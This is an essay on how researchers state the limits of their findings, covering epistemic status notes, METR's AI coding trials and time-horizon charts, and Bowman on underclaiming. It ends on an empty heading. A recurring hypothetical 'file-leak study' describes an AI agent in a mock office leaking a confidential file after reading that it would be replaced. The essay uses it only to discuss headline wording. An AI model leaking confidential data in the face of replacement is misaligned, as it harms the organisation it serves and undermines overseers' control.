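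Rice's general argument is that publishing something on a personal site implies that the author believes it strongly enough to publish it, which discourages people from posting unconventional ideas. A belief tag mostly removes this implication, though Rice concedes that a hostile reader may still hold publishing the idea against the author. *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor* similarly advises LessWrong writers not to let uncertainty stop them from sharing an idea, and to convey that uncertainty by describing how they reached their conclusion.

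A note can also improve the prose, or at least make it easier to write. Gwern's *Manual of Style*, for example, calls for unhedged writing, "even at the risk of making overly-strong claims", and provides a confidence field at the top of the page. Raemon saw the need for something similar when readers complained about a post by Sarah Constantin that sounded more certain than she was. Constantin replied that she found it harder to think while checking every sentence for modesty. A note would let her write plainly and state her confidence separately.

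Readers also benefit if they use the notes as supporters intend. Commenters may be more generous to a post marked as a first attempt, and more willing to point out its flaws. *Epistemic status* also explains how notes can interrupt an information cascade, in which people become surer of a belief by deferring to one another. Suppose B believes something only because A does. C sees that two people agree and adopts the belief. A and B then notice C and become more confident, although all three are relying on A's reason. If B had written "I believe this because A does", C would have counted one source instead of two.

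Epistemic status notes matter in a small research field where people read each other's posts, but their value depends on authors reporting the grounds for their confidence. A note with only "80% confident" would make an information cascade worse.

### Does modesty buy too much trust?

The journalist Ezra Klein raised the most serious objection in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He wondered how a note of "epistemic status, 60%" on top of 5,000 words of "super aggressive argumentation" affected readers. They might become more careful, or they might decide that the author was "super rational and self-critical" and believe everything. Klein named Scott Alexander as an example but said that many people did it. He also thought that writers were making up their percentages, and that the language of probability made their arguments sound more convincing. He said he had to watch for this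 too.

If Klein is right, epistemic status notes are a problem for the same reason they attract authors. They let an author get credit for humility while writing the rest of the post as forcefully as before.

One reply is that authors could report a change in confidence instead of a single number, for example from 40% before reading the evidence to 60% after. In odds, that is a move from 2:3 to 3:2, so the author thinks the evidence favours the claim by a factor of 2.25. A reader who started at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and accepts that assessment should end at 1:4, or 20%, rather than at the author's 60%. But this doesn't answer Klein's complaint about invented numbers, because the author now has to supply two of them.

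Another reply is to admit how weak the numbers are. When Muehlhauser published probabilities that animals such as chickens are conscious, he wrote next to them that he had little reason to believe his judgements on the subject were well calibrated. But a reader who trusts self-critical authors would trust him more for that admission too. Reporting the grounds for a conclusion and the effort behind it seems a better defence. A note such as "Five projects, each with a different client" gives readers a reason to discount the conclusion that doesn't depend on their opinion of the author.

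Others think doubts belong in the body of the text. In the discussion of Raemon's 2018 proposal, Gordon Seidoh Worley found notes at the top off-putting and suggested that people should "just be a better writer". Worley thinks that searching for words that match one's confidence makes vague beliefs clear, so an author who moves the doubt into a label skips useful work. Constantin's experience was the opposite, and each may be right about their own writing.

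The objection is stronger for readers than for writers. A reader has to remember a note at the top when reading each claim below it, whereas a limit written into the claim is there when the reader needs it. But another commenter, Adam Zerner, pointed out that a post full of "I have a reasonably strong impression that" is tiresome to read. One note could replace most of those phrases.

Another worry is that notes encourage people to publish weak work. Zuegel says openly that stating low effort lets her get away with less polished writing. Rice replies that writing already varies in quality, from careless posts to academic books, and that even poor articles occasionally contain a valuable insight, so everyone gains if notes bring more of those insights into the open. That is plausible if readers use the notes to decide what to skip, but readers who ignore them will have more weak posts to get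 through.

### Fixed labels or free text

In 2018, Raemon suggested adding two epistemic status fields to LessWrong's form for submitting posts. One would be free text, and the other a menu with the settings "Empty", "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" and "Authoritative". The menu would also guide commenters, who could be playful with an exploratory post and save serious criticism for a best guess. Raemon began his own post with "My best guess" and added that he had talked to two or three people about the idea.

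quanticle supported the proposal only if authors had to choose a label. The original purpose, on this view, was to let people compare confidence quickly, and free text had defeated it. Notes had become a "bonus field" in which authors showed how witty they were, and quanticle mostly ignored them. A friend of quanticle's ran an entire Tumblr blog of joke notes. Raemon agreed that the jokes had increased over the past year, but thought that forcing every note into one list would cost too much. They came close to a compromise in which authors could add a short explanation, perhaps 140 characters, after choosing a label. habryka, another of the site's developers, said that this was roughly the plan.

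Zerner defended the joke notes to a degree, arguing that readers can infer even from "Casual" that the author probably did little research and would have mentioned strong confidence or strong doubt. Said Achmiz replied that this kind of inference takes shared background, which Achmiz often lacked despite years of reading the site. Slider, a newer reader, found the notes so confusing that Slider felt unable to take part. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Epistemic status* later proposed linking the phrase to an explanation, and a commenter there suggested replacing it with "How sure I am of this".

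Vladimir Nesov argued against labels, comparing them to a multiple-choice test in which every option is slightly wrong. quanticle replied that losing nuance hurts the writer but helps the reader, who can then compare posts or filter them automatically. The file-leak study supports Nesov's point. "Authoritative" could describe its count and "Exploratory" its guess about other models, but "My Best Guess" would describe neither. In *Status*, Rice describes the same trade-off between standard labels and precision, and observes that Open Philanthropy's posts often explain the author's position fairly well but lack a standard form.

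There were practical difficulties too. When ESRogs asked whether the labels fitted a sample of existing posts, Raemon said he had not checked. Another user, Pattern, listed half a dozen things that authors already put in these notes, including legal disclaimers and instructions to the reader, which a confidence scale could not express. Writers who copied posts from their own blogs would have to add the label afterwards. Chris Leong pointed out that the top of a post is also its preview, so a note there takes up space that might persuade someone to read on. Leong had started putting notes after the first paragraph, which loses some of the benefit of putting the note first.

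LessWrong does not appear to have adopted the menu. Authors there and on the Effective Altruism Forum still write the note in their own words or leave it out. Readers of AI safety posts on these sites therefore have to work out each time whether "speculative" describes the evidence, the author's mood or the whole subject.

### The missing measurements

Nobody seems to have published data on how many posts have a note, or on how often the note is as confident as the text below it. There also seems to be no experiment comparing readers who saw a post with its note to readers who saw it without. The nearest evidence on Klein's suspicion comes from tests of caveats on readers of other kinds of writing. The testimony about the notes themselves comes from people who chose to write about them, and it conflicts. Zuegel's readers praised hers, while quanticle skipped most such notes.

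In 2016 Raemon thought a serious test of epistemic effort wasn't worth running, and suggested informally surveying people who had tried it. Two years later he mentioned an idea that could have produced better data, in which authors would attach probabilities to individual claims and other users would add their own. If the site had hidden the epistemic status note from a random half of those users, it could have measured whether a modest note lowered readers' confidence or, as Klein feared, raised it.

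## The case for writing the limits into the claim itself

Limitations sections, checklists and epistemic status notes are separate from the claim, so people can repeat the claim without them. Some researchers want authors to narrow the claim itself. They argue that a caveat works only if it changes the title, abstract, main figure and conclusion, because few people read anything else. If the file-leak researchers put "AI agents leak files" in their title and "we tested one model" on page nine, most readers will see only the broader statement. A title about one model in a mock office would give readers the finding and its limits together.

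This view is most developed in psychology, where many published findings failed to replicate and researchers began to ask how broadly those findings should have been stated.

### Constraints on generality

Psychologists often test students from their own university and write up the result as a fact about people in general. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality*, proposed that researchers use the discussion section of every empirical paper to state which population they expect the finding to apply to, and why.

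A methods section might report that the participants came from the subject pool at the University of Illinois, but it doesn't specify whether the authors expect the same result from all students, all adults or all mammals. If the authors leave the question open, readers may reasonably assume the widest population.

The statement covers the participants, materials, procedures and historical moment. For example, a study of political attitudes run just before an election should mention the timing even if nobody has shown that it matters. Authors list the limits they know about and those that experts would suspect, then add a stock sentence saying they have no reason to think anything else matters. That sentence commits them to the scope they have stated, so if they name all adults as their target, they accept that a replication with any sample of adults is a fair test of their finding.

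Lindsay tried the format on his own 2004 study. He and his colleagues had led students to "remember" a childhood prank that never happened, in which they and a friend put slime in a teacher's desk. Students who also saw an old class photograph were especially likely to remember it. The original article discussed its limits, but it did not mention that the friend's part in the story may have made the prank easier to imagine, or that the results might depend on the skill of the one interviewer who tested everyone. Lindsay included both points in the new statement and warned readers not to use the study's rate to predict false memories of childhood sexual abuse. But he wrote it thirteen years after the study, and most authors have to think of such limits before they publish.

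Broad claims help authors get published, so Simons and colleagues wanted editors to require the statement from every author. The same argument is made for compulsory limitations sections, and the statement has a similar weakness. It appears in the discussion, so it narrows the claim only for people who read that far.

### Owning the limitations

In *Aspiring to greater intellectual humility in science*, the psychologists Hoekstra and Vazire (2021) want the limits in the title and abstract as well. They borrow a definition of intellectual humility as "owning our limitations", which includes accepting the consequences of a flaw as well as admitting it. Under the heading "Don't bracket off limitations", they describe authors who gather all their caveats into one subsection and then interpret their results as if the caveats didn't exist. They write that doing this can feel noble and helps to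 disarm reviewers. Ter Riet and colleagues found this habit in most of the medical papers that reported any limitations.

Their recommendations cover every part of a paper. The title should not imply more than the evidence supports. If a medicine was tested on animals, for example, the title should say so. The abstract should include the study's limitations and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. The summary of results should include the result most damaging to the claim, which for the file-leak study might be the 56 runs in which the agent did not share the file. Authors should also present rival interpretations in their strongest form.

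Editors have often rewarded claims that leave the limits out. Hoekstra and Vazire quote Kail, a former editor of *Psychological Science*, who called his most common reason for rejecting a paper without review the "Pink Floyd Rejection", meaning that the work was well done and useful but only another brick in the wall. Hoekstra and Vazire therefore put most of their hope in reviewers, who lose little or nothing by asking for a narrower claim. While their article was under review, a reviewer of a different manuscript suggested to one of them that its title should mention the limits of its design. They describe the suggestion as "refreshing and liberating", because an editor was unlikely to penalise an author for following it. Having reviewers demand such candour goes further than NeurIPS's instruction not to punish it.

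Hoekstra and Vazire want authors to remain responsible after publication by insisting that press releases and reporters include the limits, and by asking outlets to correct exaggerations, although some journalists may then drop the story.

One objection is that bold claims are easier to test and refute than cautious ones. Others are that a nuanced message is harder to get across and that journals limit the number of words. The title of a published reply, *Science needs Both Humility and Audacity*, makes the case for boldness. Hoekstra and Vazire answer that bold claims help only when authors mark them as speculation and abandon them once they fail. They think that authors have to achieve clarity by understanding the subject, and that if a journal has no room for a report's limits, the report doesn't belong there. This last answer works for an article of several thousand words, but it doesn't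 help someone writing a ten-word headline or a chart title, who has to decide which limits to keep.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

METR faced that decision in July 2025, with a surprising result. Becker and colleagues had recruited 16 experienced developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

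The measure was the change in average completion time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

Over 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages showed a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks in the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and a regression corrected for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts who read a description of the study had forecast savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

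Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' familiarity with their own code and the size of the projects. Neither of these two applies to a beginner working on a small new project, so they also limit how far the finding applies. An appendix lists six conclusions that the evidence does not support. The table below paraphrases them and gives, in the right column, a few words that could be added to a title to state each limit.

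| Conclusion the trial does not support | Reason Becker and colleagues give | Words that carry the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails to speed up many or most software developers | These developers and projects do not represent most software work | "experienced open-source developers" |
| AI fails to speed up people in other kinds of work | The trial covered only software development | "developers" |
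| AI will not speed up these developers in the near future | Progress is hard to predict and has been substantial | "early-2025 AI" |
| No better use of existing tools would help in this setting | Better prompting, or training a model on the project, might produce a speed-up | "as used in this trial" |
| Developers with much more AI experience would not be faster | More experience could plausibly help | "with moderate AI experience" |
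| These developers are not faster on any task | AI seems to have sped up some of them | "on average" |

Each limit takes only a few words, so one sentence can include them all: "Early-2025 AI, as used in this trial, slowed experienced open-source developers with moderate AI experience by 19% on average." That would fit in an abstract but is too long for most headlines.

The list comes after the references, where few readers will see it. The abstract does better than most, since it mentions the developers' experience, the mature projects and the dates of the tools. But its only explicit caveat is about whether the experiment's design could have caused the slowdown, and its shortest statement of the result is "AI tooling slowed developers down". Anyone who copies only that clause leaves out most of what is in the table.

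### Why METR rejected a softer title

METR took more care over the chart than the abstract because it expected many people to see only the chart. The staff first considered giving the chart the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. That title describes the study's scope in detail but doesn't give the result, and they thought that viewers without a takeaway would make up their own.

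The next candidate title, built around the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup", emphasised the gap between belief and measurement. This was the more solid finding, since the interval for the slowdown started only 2 points above zero but 22 points above the developers' estimate of −20%. METR also expected the gap to hold in more settings than the slowdown would. A milder title would avoid encouraging the idea that AI tools are useless, which many staff thought was wrong. METR had recently published evidence that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two, and many of its researchers worried that humanity was unprepared for highly capable systems.

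METR rejected the phrase because the slowdown was "a real, measured effect" and the staff were confident in the study's internal validity. The milder title would also have fit developers who expected to save 24% of their time and saved 10%, so its readers would not learn that these developers were slower. The staff also considered that they might be overestimating what AI could do, in which case playing down a result that pointed the other way would mislead people. Titles can underclaim too, and authors are probably most tempted to do this when a result is awkward for them.

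METR's staff began with "AI Slows Down Developers" and added context to the title and subtitle a piece at a time, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, and the numbers of developers and tasks. They chose many of these details after reviewing how people had reacted to their earlier research, above all the paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete. When authors state what a result does not show, they have to guess how readers will misread it. Reviewing past reactions partly solved this problem for METR, because the staff could use mistakes that readers had already made.

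### How people reported the trial

A handful of reports can't show how most people understood the trial, but they show where its limits tend to get lost. Other writers copied a summary paragraph from METR's announcement. It describes experienced open-source developers working on their own projects with early-2025 tools, then gives the 19% slowdown and adds "AI makes them slower", where only the word "them" limits the claim to that setting.

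The programmer Simon Willison reproduced that paragraph on his blog and pointed out that the full paper contains many details missing from the summary. The blogger mjtsai (2025) also reproduced it, in *Study on AI Coding Tools*, and then quoted the journalist Thomas Claburn, whose sentence begins "Not only did the use of AI tools hinder developers". By then "them" had become "developers", with no limit on which developers or when.

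Other articles gave the limits only after stating the claim. IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* introduces the finding as "coding assistants might actually slow developers down" and describes the 16 experienced developers in the next paragraph. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, gave the number of tasks and the developers' years of experience in his post, but titled it *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*. Addressing the title to "you" encourages readers to apply a result about 16 people to themselves.

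The news story *AI coding tools may not speed up every developer, study shows* (2025) kept more of the study's limits. The word "every" makes its headline true but weaker than the finding, because readers can't tell from it that the tools slowed anyone down. The story also mentions that the code was large and complex, and it includes one of METR's disclaimers in altered form. Becker and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers. According to the story, they don't believe that it fails to, which is a stronger and more optimistic claim.

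Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains one of the projects in the trial, wrote one of the most careful short accounts of it. He gave the number of tasks and the confidence interval in his opening paragraph, right after the 19%. He also had far more context than most people who wrote about the trial.

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) joked in *Are developers finally out of a job* that people on Twitter decided the chart's result was clearly wrong, while people on Bluesky said they had known it all along. He didn't count anyone, but if he was roughly right, METR's carefully built title made little difference to people who had already made up their minds about AI.

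### The follow-up that METR called very weak evidence

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a more varied set of projects completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February, beginning with its reasons for distrusting them.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
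|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, since the coin flip would bar them from using it on about half their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

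In a hypothetical trial, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to half an hour each, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of about 22%. If the developer submits only the seven unaffected tasks, the trial finds no saving.

METR therefore thought its estimates probably understated the benefit. It judged from conversations with participants that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Both intervals in the new data also include zero, so the figures alone don't establish a speed-up.

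METR put the claim and the doubt into one sentence in its chart caption. It wrote that late-2025 AI "likely accelerated open-source developers", then, after a comma, that selection effects (the missing developers and tasks) hide the true speed-up. This is a good attempt, but a reader who stops at the comma has read a complete claim without the caveat about selection effects.

People did stop early, and some went wrong in the other direction. The title of a blog post from the following week, *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), presents the two trials as a measured reversal at a particular moment. METR's second trial started in August and can't date a change, and METR didn't trust it to measure one. The literature review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the follow-up left the original developers' estimate "essentially unchanged", when it had moved from 19% slower to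 18% faster. METR's wording may have contributed to the mistake, because it wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which a hurried reader could easily match with the earlier 19%. The review does repeat METR's caveat, "very weak evidence", but applies it to the result for the new developers, whereas METR had applied it to the size of the change since early 2025.

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) got it right by reporting a different finding, that METR thought the benefits of AI were growing but could no longer measure them reliably with this design, because developers wouldn't work without the tools. METR was surest of this finding, and it needs no caveat. Adding scope words works when a study has measured something in a narrow setting, as the first trial had. When researchers doubt the measurement itself, it is safer to make that doubt the headline.

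### The chart that readers took to be about everything

METR had become more careful because of the reception of its earlier paper, which introduced the time horizon, a measure of what AI agents can do. METR gives an agent many software tasks that people have also done, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The paper's title mentioned AI's ability to complete long tasks but not software or automatic scoring, and many people took the trend in time horizons to cover tasks of every kind. METR later wrote that it wished it had been clearer in certain places, "like the blog post".

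*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objects that many readers took METR's trend as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, which the study doesn't establish. Nearly a year after the paper came out, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) correctly described the chart as a measure of software development ability, but two paragraphs later it reported that, according to METR, "AI is getting twice as good" about every seven months.

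That sentence contains a second mistake, because an AI that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. He recommends reading time horizons together with plots of human time against difficulty for AI, which would not fit into a chart title.

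The exact numbers are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the set of tasks in January, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 went down by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 went up by 55%, so the trend became steeper. A horizon that doubles every 109 days grows about tenfold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold. METR reported that the new figure was within the old confidence interval, but added that the interval assumes an entirely new set of tasks, when many tasks were in both sets.

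*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) identifies the human side of the comparison as the weak point. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known. If its testers were systematically faster or slower than typical people, by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, so the growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. Models may also have seen solutions to some of the tasks in training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR acknowledges that about a third of the tasks in the collection it drew on have public solutions.

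Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The measure still covers only public models and tasks with checkable answers, and a model with a ten-hour horizon would fail about half the time on tasks of that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' title also qualifies the claim more than the 2025 title did. It restricts the claim to capabilities relevant to AI research and development, and its second half adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

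METR had also tested some tasks outside its old scope. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. It also asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America wrote in its headline that AI gains continue on verifiable tasks but "Lag on Judgment". This is one outlet summarising a story from *MIT Technology Review*, whose reporters know the subject well, but it kept a distinction that Coast FM had lost in February. Journalists probably find it easier to repeat a limit when it is a result, because "AI did badly on judgement" is more newsworthy than "we did not test judgement".

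METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main caveat before its findings. Anthropic, the company under assessment, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Newsroom America mentioned the assessment in a single sentence, calling it "heavily redacted" and writing that AI "might" be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

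People have extended the time-horizon line anyway. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI does there. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Companies and benchmarks measure task length differently, so the exact ratios may not mean much. But a gap that large shows how much the qualifier "tasks with checkable answers" can matter.

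### Rewriting the file-leak headline

The file-leak researchers can work the way METR did, starting from this:

> AI agents leak company files when facing replacement

They should keep the leak in the claim and correct the words around it. A claim with a safer subject, such as "Mock offices can reveal unsafe behaviour in AI agents", is true, but like "Developers Overestimate Speedup" it leaves out the most important thing they saw.

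The revised claim replaces "AI agents" with the singular "AI model", and "company files" with a confidential file in a mock office. It uses "leaked" to report something that happened, since "leak" describes a habit, and adds "in 24 of 80 test runs" to give the frequency. It drops "when facing replacement" because most people will read that phrase as the cause.

> AI model in a mock office leaked a confidential file in 24 of 80 test runs

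The replacement message can move to the subtitle, which has room for its caveat:

> The agent had just read that a newer system would replace it. We ran no trials without that message, so we don't know whether it made a difference.

A headline shared on its own leaves out the most dramatic detail but is accurate. Even if an editor cuts "in a mock office", readers can see from "test runs" that this was an experiment. The headline has no room for other limits, such as the single wording of the message and the chance that the agent recognised the office as a test, so those still have to go in the abstract and the limitations section.

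The new headline is duller than the old one, and an editor will probably want to restore the mention of replacement. Adding "after reading that it would be replaced" would give the correct order of events, but many readers would still take it as the reason.

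## The case that caveats do little or mislead

Supporters of limitations sections, epistemic status notes and narrower titles disagree about where a caveat should go, but they all assume that it helps. Sceptics doubt this. Some think authors write caveats mainly to get past reviewers, and others think authors use them to protect themselves while overclaiming. Others worry that caution itself misleads people by making AI look weaker than it is. These arguments lead to different predictions, so evidence against one doesn't refute the others.

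### Caveats as ritual

According to the ritual argument, limitations sections can become useless without anyone lying, because authors learn which limitations are safe to mention and reviewers only check that the section exists.

In medical education, Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, list the stock limitations as a single institution, self-reported data and a small sample. They advise authors to leave out limitations that apply to most studies and discuss only those that bear on the problem at hand. In AI safety, "we tested a small number of models" and "our environment was simulated" are probably equivalents.

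Peer review helps explain how authors write about limitations. Lingard (2015), in *The art of limitations*, suggests that some authors admit flaws so that reviewers won't think they missed them, while others play flaws down because they expect reviewers to use them as a reason for rejection. Both groups are writing for reviewers, and readers who want to apply the finding learn little.

One machine learning researcher told Smith and colleagues that a paper can be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many. The obvious response is to list a few mild ones. Reviewers would struggle to notice that authors had picked the mildest, because the field has no agreed measure of severity. Another interviewee recalled machine learning colleagues who kept asking for a sort of "Richter scale" so they would know which limitations to put first.

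Checklists show similar signs. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed the ACL Rolling Review checklists that EMNLP published for its 2025 papers. In the main conference, 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" were missing or had ten words or fewer. About 15.5% of the checklists had contradictory answers, for example that the paper used no data, code or models and that it documented them. Some authors who said they had discussed the risks of their work pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details.

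Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word counts are a crude measure of effort, since ten words can be enough. They propose a minimum length, which would probably produce longer filler. They also propose disabling questions that no longer apply once an author has answered "no" to the general one, which would remove the contradictions but wouldn't make anyone think harder about the paper.

The best reply to the claim that any limitations section will do is that reviewers respond to what the section contains. Ross and Bibler Zaidi cite research in medical education in which one of reviewers' top reasons for recommending acceptance was how well a paper's interpretation took account of the study's limitations. This evidence comes from reviewers' own reports in one field, but it contradicts the claim. Lingard is as critical of bad sections as the sceptics are, and still wants authors to write better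 ones. In one of Lingard's examples, the authors explain that they interviewed only academic paediatricians, which may be why research featured so heavily in their results. Readers who work outside universities then know which part of the finding to discount. A useless section takes up half a page, but a conference that abolished limitations sections would lose the useful ones too.

If the ritual argument is right, requiring a limitations section will produce more sections and more words, but the share of papers that disclose their most damaging flaw will stay the same. A rough test of whether a limitation is specific is to paste it into other papers on the same subject. "Our environment was simulated" would still be true in most of them, while "We ran no trials without the replacement message" would make sense only in the original paper. If defenders of the requirement are right, it should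 lead authors to write more limitations as specific as the second.

### Caveats as cover

One argument is that caveats give authors cover. Authors who know the limits of their work can write them down, keep a strong title and abstract, and point to the limitations section when someone objects.

Philosophers call this a motte and bailey, after a medieval castle with a pleasant but hard-to-defend courtyard (the bailey) and a fortified mound (the motte) to which people retreated under attack. In an argument, the bold claim is the bailey and the cautious one is the motte. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* applies the idea to psychology, where researchers without an experiment avoid the word "causes" and write "predicts" or "is associated with". Yet they often recommend policies in the same discussion section where they warn readers not to draw causal conclusions. According to the paper's subtitle,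 the ambiguous wording can raise readers' opinion of a study's quality and policy relevance, which is close to what Klein suspected of epistemic status notes.

The file-leak researchers could write a paper like this without a single false sentence:

| Part | What the researchers write | Why it is accurate | What many readers will conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Facing Replacement: Confidential File Leaks by an AI Agent" | It names the subject, and there was one agent | AI agents leak files to resist replacement |
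| Abstract | "After learning that a newer system would replace it, the agent leaked a confidential file in 30% of runs." | The order of events and the rate are right | The message caused the leaks |
| Discussion | "Companies should consider what they tell agents about planned replacements." | It is a suggestion, not a finding | The researchers know that the message matters |
| Limitations | "We used one model in a simulated office, ran no trials without the message, and make no causal claims." | All of it is true | These are careful people |

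In experiments by Gershman and Ullman (*Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, 2023), participants took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. A sentence that puts the message before the leak probably invites the same inference, so readers who take the abstract as a causal claim are not being especially careless.

The paper's recommendation about what to tell agents disregards its own limitations section. The advice makes sense only if the message affects how often agents leak, and according to that section, nobody checked whether it does. Readers can test any paper this way by asking whether its main recommendation would still be good advice if the worst limitation turned out to matter.

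In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) read the abstracts of 60 observational studies that followed people over time, all published in *The BMJ* in 2018. Twelve (20%) were inconsistent about causation. Nine of those set out to examine an association but drew a causal conclusion, in some cases by recommending action, such as a prevention strategy. The other three set out to measure an effect but reported only an association. Eleven of the twelve had the same inconsistency when first submitted, so peer review had not removed it. The researchers checked the submitted versions of only these twelve papers, so reviewers may have caught other inconsistencies before publication.

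Machine learning researchers have a motive to write this way too. One of the people Smith and colleagues interviewed said that the field values generalisable work more, so "in research you want to overemphasize your generalizability", even when the work doesn't necessarily generalise.

Defenders of caveats can answer that the caveat exposes the overclaiming. Without the last row of the table, nobody outside the team would know that there were no comparison runs, and nothing would contradict the strong abstract. On this view, the cover argument supports a rule that the abstract and the limitations section must agree. NeurIPS's question about claims points in that direction. Puhan and colleagues proposed a similar rule for medicine, under which authors would name their one or two main limitations in the abstract and write a conclusion that reflects how serious they are. Motive is also hard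 to infer, since an honest author with 200 words for an abstract can produce the same paper as a cynic.

Softening the language does little to help. Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020), in *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*, argue that psychologists who avoid causal language still interpret their findings as causal, but implicitly and without stating their assumptions. They think the taboo also harms study design, and recommend that researchers discuss causes openly. The file-leak researchers would then have to write that they want to know whether the message causes leaks, and that their result answers this only if the agent would not have leaked the file without the message.

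The argument that caveats serve as cover for broad claims predicts that authors who disclose a serious limitation will write titles and abstracts as broad as everyone else's. Ter Riet and colleagues' survey of medical papers gives this some support, since most authors who reported limitations did not temper their conclusions. The argument also predicts that readers of the full paper will believe its main claim about as firmly as people who never saw the caveat, and will trust the authors at least as much. Journalists would repeat the abstract, and the authors would answer complaints by citing their limitations section. If authors who admit to serious flaws usually narrow their titles, the argument is wrong about most of them.

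### Bowman on underclaiming

Both arguments assume the danger is that people will believe too much. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, worried that researchers in natural language processing had overcorrected for years of hype and were describing language models as less capable than they were. Researchers usually overclaim about their own systems, but the underclaiming he described was often about other people's.

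Several of his examples are old failures that authors presented as current. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that an algorithm could alter a reading test in ways that fooled the best models but not people. The strongest model scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two versions of the altered test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77, which about halved the errors, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

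Papers analysing language models often lagged behind the newest models. Bowman randomly sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. BERT did slightly worse than guessing on one test of common sense. DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could usually have tested with the same methods, scored 96%.

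Another example is a popular method of building difficult tests, in which people write questions and keep the ones that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores 0% on the finished test, however capable the model is. Someone could even use this method to build a test on which a careful human would score zero, because people also disagree about many answers. Such tests can help researchers find weaknesses, but authors cited the low scores as measurements of what models could do.

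Bowman argued that underclaiming damages researchers' credibility with the people who use language systems. Suppose a company can see that its hiring software works well for its purposes. If researchers say the software doesn't understand language, the company has little reason to believe their true warning that it is biased against some applicants. Some researchers may play up weaknesses to discourage harmful uses, but Bowman thought this could easily backfire.

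Underclaiming also leaves people unprepared. Bowman expected better language models to cause upheaval in education, medicine and law, and to make surveillance and misinformation campaigns more effective. He also took seriously the arguments that highly capable AI could be catastrophic. Governments and researchers need time to prepare, and they will start late if they keep reading in the literature that the technology doesn't work.

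He conceded that hype was real and harmful, and thought that careful evaluation would reduce both problems. For authors who report a failure, he proposed a rule with three parts:

- say what kind of model failed
- say whether it is significantly less capable than the best available
- say whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it

He deliberately had no matching rule for successes. Developers try to carry successes over to the next generation of models and get rid of failures.

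### The Frontier Lag audit

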